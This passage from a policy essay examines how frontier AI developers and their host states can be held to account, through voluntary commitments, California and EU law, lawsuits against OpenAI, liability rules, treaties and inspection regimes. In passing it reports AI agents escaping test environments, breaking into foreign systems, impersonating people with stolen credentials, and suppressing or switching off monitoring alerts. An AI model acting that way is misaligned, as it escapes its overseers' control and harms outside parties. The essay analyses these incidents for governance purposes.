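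The Seoul summit commitments set a clearer test, because each company was supposed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published one by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept or specified when it would pause development. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored only 52%.

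The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival.

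These scores are an assessment that the companies' promises did not provide for. But the scorers cannot require the companies to explain themselves, and a low score has no effect unless customers, investors or legislators act on it.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

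The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments because it assigns someone to check compliance. As in financial auditing, a company pays its auditor and a committee of its board receives the findings. But in financial auditing, the law requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion, regulators inspect the auditors, and investors can sue if the accounts are false. AI companies face none of these checks under the accord, and they design the controls that the auditor assesses.

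Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised to name one person and a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, so the overseers could not fine a company for breaking it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump also expected the companies to be "policing each other". Google would have a commercial reason to expose a failure at OpenAI, but it has no right to inspect the company for one.

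A president has other ways to put pressure on a company. In June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, a much heavier consequence than most fines. An AI company might therefore keep to the accord to stay on good terms with the White House. That is a weak form of accountability, since an administration could punish or spare a company regardless of whether it had kept its promises. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

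### Fines and orders

The table shows who judges a developer under each arrangement and what can follow.

| Arrangement | Standard | Explanation | Judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Eight broad promises | Public reports, promised for one of the eight | No official judge | None in law |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A framework that the company writes | The published framework | No official judge | None in law |
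| White House accord (2026) | Controls that the company designs | To the company's board | An auditor that the company hires | None in law |
| California, SB 53 | The company's own framework, and duties to publish and report | Public documents and incident reports | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | Much the same, with a new state office | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
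| EU AI Act | Legal duties, including to assess and reduce systemic risks | Documents and access to models, on demand | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes and 3% of its turnover in about 11 days. A court could find several violations of SB 53, but the penalty is still more likely to embarrass a large developer than to change its budget.

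SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement that the law forbids, failing to report a qualifying incident or breaking its own framework, but not for causing an incident. An early dispute showed how hard it can be to prove that a company broke a standard it wrote itself. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could not ask a court to decide between the two readings, because SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for the penalty.

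Some disclosure laws contain no penalty. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's separate law on training data has no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to use general consumer law to enforce it. xAI has challenged that law in court, arguing that it forces developers to give up trade secrets without compensation.

The European rules have stronger consequences. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, refuses access to a model, or gives incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market. For a company with many European customers, a withdrawal could cost more than the maximum fine.

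The Commission's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins are the first serious test of these powers, and the Commission is still collecting explanations. Before it can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance. European enforcement is therefore likely to take much longer than developing the next models.

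### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and do not mention AI. He did not rely on SB 53, which the Hugging Face break-in had not triggered.

The unfair competition law forbids businesses to act in unlawful, unfair or fraudulent ways. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under constant watch, even though it knew its protections were inadequate. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. Bonta argues that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to pay for protection from one company's experiments.

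Bonta also makes a bolder claim, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), by counting the agents' impersonation and use of stolen credentials among OpenAI's own fraudulent acts. If a court agrees, a developer could be liable for its agents' deception even if no employee meant to deceive anyone. Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). A California law in force since January 2026 similarly bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

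Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, so the company's candour made it easier to sue. Bonta cites its promises about monitoring, its Preparedness Framework and its later admissions. One admission, published in October, was that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

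OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state learned of the others because it had the legal power to ask, but it still knows little about them. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get the logs, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce them and penalise it for refusing.

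Bonta asks the court to order an end to the alleged practices, removal of the nuisance, repayment of money improperly obtained, and surrender of profits. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California judges counted more than 240,000 misleading communications by Johnson & Johnson and imposed about $302 million in penalties under this law and a related one. Bonta may therefore win more money from the claim about misleading statements than from the incidents.

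The court order probably matters more than the money. A judge could in effect set part of the safety standard that the legislature left to developers, by requiring better isolation of test environments or regular outside checks. The judge could also punish OpenAI for disobeying the order.

None of these allegations has been proved. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI could also argue that a word like "robust" is too vague to be false. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed similar break-ins, which gives some support to the complaint about being singled out, but this is a better reason to investigate the other companies than to drop this case.

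Four advocacy groups have sued the leading American developers. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Unlike the attorney general, private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so the companies are likely to contest the groups' right to sue.

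Both suits mention the intrusion into an Australian government health database. An order to test models more safely would protect Australians as much as Californians. But civil penalties go to the state and the county, so Australian patients would receive none of the money.

### Claims by people who were harmed

People who want compensation usually have to sue for it themselves. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a relative of someone who died brings most of the available claims: defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Florida, which in June became the first state to sue OpenAI, also brought product liability claims and named Sam Altman personally, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

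To win a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Product liability can be easier because the claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Whether it applies depends on whether a chatbot counts as a product, like a car, or a service, like professional advice. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against Character.AI to proceed as far as it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes such theories as untested.

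Harm that crosses a border adds further problems. If a Californian company's agent caused a patient's death at a Belgian hospital, as in the earlier example, the family could sue in Belgium or the United States.

- **Belgium.** The courts can hear the case because the harm happened there, and under EU rules they would normally apply Belgian law. If the family won and the company did not pay, they might have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. No treaty in force between the United States and the EU guarantees that it would.
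- **California.** The courts have clear authority over a company based there, and the family could demand internal documents before trial. But the judge could decide that Belgium was the more suitable place. An American court did this in 1986, when it sent the claims over the Bhopal gas disaster to India, and the survivors ended up with a settlement that many considered far too small.

People outside the United States have already sued in California. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who blames ChatGPT for a delusional episode, filed *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) in Los Angeles. Unlike the Belgian patient, who never agreed to any terms, Brooks was a user, so OpenAI's terms of service may affect where and how his claim proceeds.

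The family's hardest task is to prove what the agent did, because the developer holds the logs. A new EU directive, which covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, would help. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A family suing in Belgium could also ask an American federal court to order the company to produce evidence for the case.

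The directive has a large gap for incidents like those of summer 2026. A company can avoid liability under it by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service, which is probably true of a research model that escapes during testing. The family would then have to prove negligence under ordinary Belgian law. The hospital would also need another basis for claiming its own losses, since only individuals can claim under the directive. The signatories of the Paris Call recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders, and closing this gap would be a good first step.

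### Developer, deployer and user

Blame for the Hugging Face break-in was easy to assign because OpenAI alone built the models, ran them and set the task. Usually a developer supplies a model, another company deploys it in a product, and a user decides what to do with it.

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that a former boyfriend had used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her and had sent them to her family and clients (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)). He is responsible for sending them, but she claims that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and produced official-looking documents faster than a person could have written them. She had no contract with OpenAI and could not have protected herself by choosing a different chatbot.

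Responsibility is easiest to justify when each party answers for what it controls. Only the developer can test a model before release or change how it is trained. A hospital that deploys the model decides whether a nurse checks its advice, and the nurse can notice when an answer is absurd. But the hospital can't guard against a weakness that the developer hasn't disclosed, so a developer that withholds test results should bear more of the responsibility for any resulting harm.

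Courts can divide responsibility by percentage. Suppose a California jury in a negligence case puts 70% of the fault on the user, 20% on the developer and 10% on the deployer, and awards $1 million for medical costs and lost earnings and $2 million for suffering. Each defendant owes only its share of the award for suffering, but the victim can collect the whole $1 million from any of them. If the user and deployer have no money, the developer pays $1 million plus 20% of $2 million, or $1.4 million. This rule gives a wealthy developer a reason to care how its customers use a model.

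A developer has little control over an open-weight model after release, so it can be held to account mainly for the decision to release it. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

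That threshold is poorly suited to the removal of safeguards, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model. A person who removes the refusals from an open model and republishes it would usually not become its provider under the guidelines. They could still be liable under ordinary law for harm they cause, if anyone can identify them. The original developer might also be liable if it should have foreseen the removal. That argument is reasonable now that the technique is widely known, but courts have not settled it.

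Enforcement is also harder when the developer is abroad. The EU requires foreign providers of the most capable models to appoint a representative in the Union, so the AI Office has someone to contact. A court in California would struggle to enforce a damages award against a Chinese developer with no American assets, and even an order to withdraw the model would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

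### Employees who report

Regulators, courts and claimants need evidence that a company may prefer to keep private. Employees can supply it without waiting for a subpoena. Bonta's complaint, for instance, quotes current and former OpenAI staff warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

Companies have sometimes put employees at financial risk for speaking out. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the clause after journalists published it.

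SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month and brief their directors every quarter. An engineer on another team who discovered such a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking and so offers little protection if the danger breaks no law.

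European protection is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it also protects contractors, job applicants and former employees. An employer that dismisses someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had another reason. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

Neither system handles transatlantic reports well. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the authorities to which an employee can safely report. An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool, but European law would probably not protect their job if the company identified them. California could fix this by adding to that list the regulators of countries where the developer sells its models.

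Whistleblowers may misunderstand what they see or have a grievance against a manager, so a regulator has to check their claims. But they can reveal that a document exists, which helps the regulator ask for it by name.

### Do penalties discourage candour?

Three months after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face breach, California used the company's reports against it. If other developers respond by disclosing less, governments could lose information worth more than the fines, because they still understand these risks poorly.

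The opposing argument is that disclosure without consequences changes little. More than a year after 16 companies made promises to the White House in 2023, 11 of them had published nothing that satisfied the researchers assessing them about how they protected their models from theft. OpenAI's voluntary public reports, made before any penalty was at stake, covered about a third of the incidents it later admitted to the attorney general.

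That comparison is inconclusive, because some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial or still under investigation. OpenAI also announced tighter test environments and more monitoring well before California sued. Customers, staff and the prospect of new laws can put pressure on a company even without court action.

Whether a penalty encourages companies to report incidents depends largely on what it is for. The earlier calculation for a government hiding an outbreak also applies to a company hiding an incident. In that calculation, reporting was the better choice only if the chance of discovery was at least 60%. Doubling the losses from disclosure, for example by fining every incident, raises that threshold to 76%. Quadrupling the penalty for concealment lowers it to 30%.

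American law has a precedent for punishing concealment, which suggests to other companies that covering up a data breach may harm them more than the breach itself. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers, and the company paid the hackers and kept quiet for a year. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

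SB 53 already follows this principle, but its reporting duty is too narrow to have covered the Hugging Face breach. A wider duty, with larger fines for companies that conceal incidents and smaller ones for those that report promptly, would protect candour better than a general promise of leniency.

Leniency should not cover recklessness. If a company keeps running a dangerous test after its own staff have warned against it, prompt disclosure does nothing for the people it has harmed. Bonta alleges both recklessness and concealment, and the court's treatment of these allegations will affect what other developers publish. Unlike a penalty based on misleading assurances and withheld records, one based mainly on the 27 incidents that OpenAI disclosed would give other developers a reason to disclose less.

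## Holding states to account

California can sue OpenAI, but Australia has much less power over a company in San Francisco. After one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare portal, the Australian government could have asked whether the United States had done enough to prevent it. Under a duty that lawyers call due diligence, international law requires a state to take reasonable care that companies on its territory don't cause significant harm in other countries. It does not make the state responsible for everything those companies do.

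### From a smelter to the climate

The duty to prevent serious cross-border harm grew out of a dispute between the United States and Canada. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration. The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938 and set limits on the smelter's operation in 1941. It ruled that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

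In 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible after mines in its waters killed 44 British sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned passing ships. It let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the place where any direct evidence would be. A country harmed by an AI agent would also need to rely on indirect evidence, since the developer usually holds the logs.

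In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted articles setting out a state's duty to prevent significant harm abroad from lawful activities, including those with a low probability of disastrous harm. The state should authorise these activities in advance, have the risk assessed, and notify and consult the countries that might suffer. It may withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but must cooperate in good faith to provide as much as it can. The Commission had put harm from lawful acts on its agenda in 1978 and finished the work in 2006 with principles on allocating losses, according to a United Nations history. Governments have not turned either text into a treaty.

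The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change, issued in July 2025, is the most authoritative recent statement of the duty. According to the text issued by the United Nations, a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but does not have to succeed. The more likely and serious the harm, the more a state must do, and it cannot disregard "plausible indications of potential risks", according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) notes that a breach is an internationally wrongful act. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, so a country could object to a breach even if it were not the main victim.

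The table applies the main elements to a state that hosts frontier developers, with the United States as the example.

| Element of due diligence | What it might require for AI | American practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests before release and before risky internal use | Federal testers work by agreement; California makes large developers publish summaries of their own assessments |
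| Prior authorisation | A licence for the most dangerous activities | Neither SB 53 nor the White House accord requires one |
| Vigilant enforcement | A regulator that can inspect logs and stop a test | California can sue; Washington suspended two models in June 2026 |
| Notice to other states | Warnings when agents reach foreign systems | No duty in California's law; a new incident channel with China |
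| Attention to science and international standards | Rules that change as evidence of danger grows | Developers write their own safety frameworks |

### Where lawyers disagree about AI

The climate opinion concerns the environment, and the Commission's articles cover only harm through physical consequences. If an agent shuts down hospital equipment, the consequences are clearly physical, but they may not be if it copies a database.

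Governments have already debated states' responsibility for hacking from their territory. In 2015 they agreed at the UN that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations, but they described this as a voluntary norm. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) describes the resulting controversy over whether a general legal rule also applies. France, Germany and Japan have said that states have a legal duty. The United States and Britain have replied that there is too little state practice to establish one. Some lawyers agree with them and regard a binding cyber duty as a reform scholars want rather than existing law. Others think the label matters little, because states' older duties to protect other countries and individuals also apply to harm done through computers. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) examines due diligence obligations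 in the use of AI.

The case for applying the older duties to an attack that kills people is persuasive, because the reasoning about the mines in Albania's waters did not depend on the type of weapon. The case is weaker for the Medicare portal, since the harm may not have been significant and nothing suggests that American officials knew about the agent in time to stop it.

Lawyers also disagree about how much proof of danger a state needs before it has to act. The ICJ set a stringent standard for climate change partly because science had "indisputably established" the risk. The risk of human extinction from AI has not been established in that way, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states must still regulate AI to reduce it. The paper bases this duty on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty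 is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. International human rights law doesn't directly bind private companies, so the paper argues that governments have to regulate them.

Druzin and colleagues point out that the UN's Human Rights Committee expects states to guard against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. However, they acknowledge that the European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. The argument is also harder to apply to China and the United States, where it matters most. China has signed the main treaty on civil and political rights but not ratified it, and the United States maintains that its duties under the treaty do not extend to people abroad. It would be easier to defend a narrower claim about AI agents breaking into computers in other countries, because this has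 already happened and governments can foresee that it will happen again without relying on a theory about extinction.

Proving the link between a state's failure and the damage would be hard too. Marques (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*, writes that the complexity of machine-learning models creates new legal problems. A claimant might have to show that a particular inspection would have prevented something an AI agent did months later.

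Victims would need compensation even if the state had taken every reasonable precaution. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what happens afterwards, especially when the harm crosses borders. Tran outlines a global system of compensation but recognises that rivalry between states makes it harder to achieve. Space law offers a precedent, although no state has accepted similar liability for AI. Under a 1972 convention, a state must pay for damage on the ground from any object it launches, or that a company launches from its territory, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

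The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, however strong the claim. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China has not given any. The General Assembly could vote to request an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, and neither country could veto the request. The opinion would clarify the law but would not bind any state. The United States began withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement before the court issued its climate opinion and completed the withdrawal six months afterward.

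### The Council of Europe convention

A treaty could remove some of this doubt by stating what each government must do about AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. GPPi, a Berlin research institute, calls it a product of both "ambition and compromise".

The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) reflects the compromise. Article 8 requires each party to have measures that ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risk. Article 9 requires measures for accountability when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 25 requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", on AI's significant effects on these values, including risks that arise in research or in private companies.

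A government decides for itself which measures are adequate. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), measures can include existing laws, non-binding guidance and industry agreements that support self-regulation. The United States signed the convention in 2024. If it ratified, it could try to present the White House accord as part of its compliance.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each state chooses between applying the convention's principles and obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations on this choice: Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.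 Leaving this choice to states is a serious weakness in the convention's coverage of frontier AI, because private companies build nearly all the leading models.

The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still respect international law, but a government could use the exclusion to avoid discussing a model's hacking ability. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably cover a test whose agents escape and break into a health database. The duty to exchange information in Article 25 applies even to excluded research, which makes that article more useful than the rest of the convention for events inside laboratories.

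Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined, within two years and periodically after that. The report covers what the state has done about public authorities and private companies. The Conference can identify problems, make recommendations and help to settle disputes amicably, but it cannot inspect a country, compel an answer or impose a penalty. Article 26 requires each state to have an independent domestic body that oversees compliance, and citizens may find that body a more useful forum than the Conference.

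None of this is binding yet, because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three member states. If all four did so on 10 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first national reports would be due by spring 2029.

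China has not signed the treaty and currently cannot, because only Council members, the EU and the countries that took part in the negotiations may sign. Once the treaty is in force, other states can join by invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties.

### Declarations and audits

If the convention takes effect, its parties will depend on what each government reports about itself. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors and shows the risk of leaving such reports unchecked. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, which now cover high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes.

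In the mid-2010s, about 70 of the Biological Weapons Convention's roughly 175 members, or 40%, submitted a declaration in a typical year, and the share didn't pass half until the early 2020s. Some members keep their declarations from the public. Nobody verifies the declarations, so the Soviet Union was able to take part from 1987 while tens of thousands of people worked on its secret biological weapons programme. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992. Members negotiated for years over a protocol with inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, citing risks to national security and business secrets.

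The declarations still have some use. Other governments can compare them with intelligence, and a country that omits a known laboratory has to explain why. For AI, governments could declare their largest data centres, the developers they supervise and the serious incidents they know of. But a government's declaration that it has no dangerous projects would deserve little trust by itself.

Civil aviation has a stronger arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has run compulsory audits of its member states since 1999. The audits assess governments rather than airlines, checking whether each country's aviation authority has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and fixing the problems it finds. At first, ICAO shared most of the results only with governments. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities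 agreed that states should consent to publication within two years, and that ICAO would name any that refused. Nearly all consented, and anyone can now look up a country's scores.

Publishing safety findings has had consequences for states. ICAO audited Thailand in early 2015 and found serious failings in how it certified airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new Thai flights, ICAO published a warning in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand reorganised its regulator and checked its airlines again, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The pressure came from countries that controlled access to their own airports, as ICAO itself could not fine Thailand or ground aircraft.

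An audit can miss a failure inside a well-resourced regulator. The United States had scored far above the world average in ICAO's audits, yet its aviation authority certified the Boeing 737 MAX without understanding the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes. For AI, auditors could check whether a government has the legal power to obtain a developer's logs, people who can interpret them and a way to receive incident reports. They would not need to see any model parameters, so inspections would pose a much smaller security risk. ICAO's auditors work from agreed standards, but governments have yet to write equivalent ones for supervising frontier AI.

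### Inspections and independent measurement

The IAEA checks nuclear activities directly. Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them and accept inspections, called safeguards, of their nuclear material. In the 1980s Iraq was one of these states, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with wider powers discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The earlier inspectors had mainly verified the material Iraq declared.

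IAEA members responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. The Protocol is optional. About 140 states now apply it, but Iran stopped doing so in 2021.

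Detecting a violation doesn't guarantee a response. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused them access to two suspect sites, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposes an international agency for AI, drawing on the example of the IAEA. However, the United States and China are among the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards only at civilian sites that they offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same limits could inspect nearly every state except those with the most advanced models.

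Scientists can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, without entering a country. None of the other arrangements has this advantage. Members had to end production of CFC-11, a gas once common in foam insulation, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China.

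China disputed the scale of the problem at first but raided factories and tightened its monitoring. Two studies in 2021 found that global emissions had fallen by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. Scientists could not locate the sources of the whole rise, because large parts of the world had no suitable instruments.

No instrument can detect a training run from the air in the same way. The closest equivalent is testing open-weight models, which a government can do without permission from the developer or its home country. Outsiders can therefore examine many Chinese models, which are open-weight, more closely than the closed American ones.

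| Check on the state | Who supplies the evidence | Weakness in practice | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The government itself | Low participation; false declarations | Lists of data centres, developers and incidents |
| Audits | Outside auditors, with the government's cooperation | Can miss failures in a regulator that looks capable | Tests of a regulator's powers, staff and procedures |
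| Inspections | International inspectors on site | Limited access; exemptions for powerful states | Visits to data centres to check what chips are doing |
| Independent measurement | Scientists outside the country | Gaps in coverage | Tests of open-weight models; tracking of chips, electricity use and agents' activity online |

### Seven kinds of pressure

These methods produce evidence, but someone still has to make a powerful state respond to it. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, lists seven mechanisms that can constrain those who hold power internationally. The table shows how they apply to the United States and China.

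| Mechanism | How it works | Force against the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors remove or discipline subordinates | None from outside, since no authority stands above either state |
| Supervisory | One organisation oversees another | Weak; both can veto Security Council decisions |
| Fiscal | Funders demand accounts and withhold money | Weak; both give international bodies far more than they receive |
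| Legal | Courts and tribunals rule on conduct | Weak abroad without consent; American courts can constrain their own government |
| Market | Investors, customers and trading partners go elsewhere | Real, but both can retaliate |
| Peer | Counterparts evaluate one another | Real where a state wants its partners' cooperation |
| Public reputation | Others think less of the state | Real but uneven |

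The market, peer and reputational mechanisms are therefore the most promising. They need no court or higher authority, and powerful states have sometimes given way to them. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel. After the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them, the European Union prepared to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports, including goods from politically important states. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003. Supporters of this approach have an even better example in the CFC-11 findings, because China acted on them after public exposure and diplomatic pressure, without any formal penalty.

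The EU could use market access in a similar way for AI, through the conditions that its AI Act already sets. Frontier developers want European customers, and their complaints about losing them would reach the US government faster than a diplomatic protest. Peer pressure could also have some effect, because the United States relies on allies for intelligence, military bases and parts of the chip supply chain.

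There are strong reasons to doubt that this will be enough. When the ICJ ruled in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua, the United States ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 China rejected a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Even the trade system that produced the steel case has lost much of its force, because the United States blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals body until it stopped working in 2019. States can also use market pressure to oppose regulation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, and many of those countries depend on American AI models.

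In the cases where pressure worked, states gave up fairly little by complying. China closed illegal factories that made an obsolete gas, and Bush dropped tariffs that were already hurting American steel users. The Chinese and US governments both see AI leadership as a matter of national power, so shame or lost sales are unlikely to make them stop training their best models. The same pressure might still persuade them to take less demanding steps, such as investigating when a company's agents enter foreign computers, requiring developers to keep logs or letting outsiders audit a regulator.

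Stricter limits would need stronger enforcement. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, members could respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt a country's dangerous AI projects. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council. That gives both countries a reason to join, but if one cheated, the only other council member would be its main rival.

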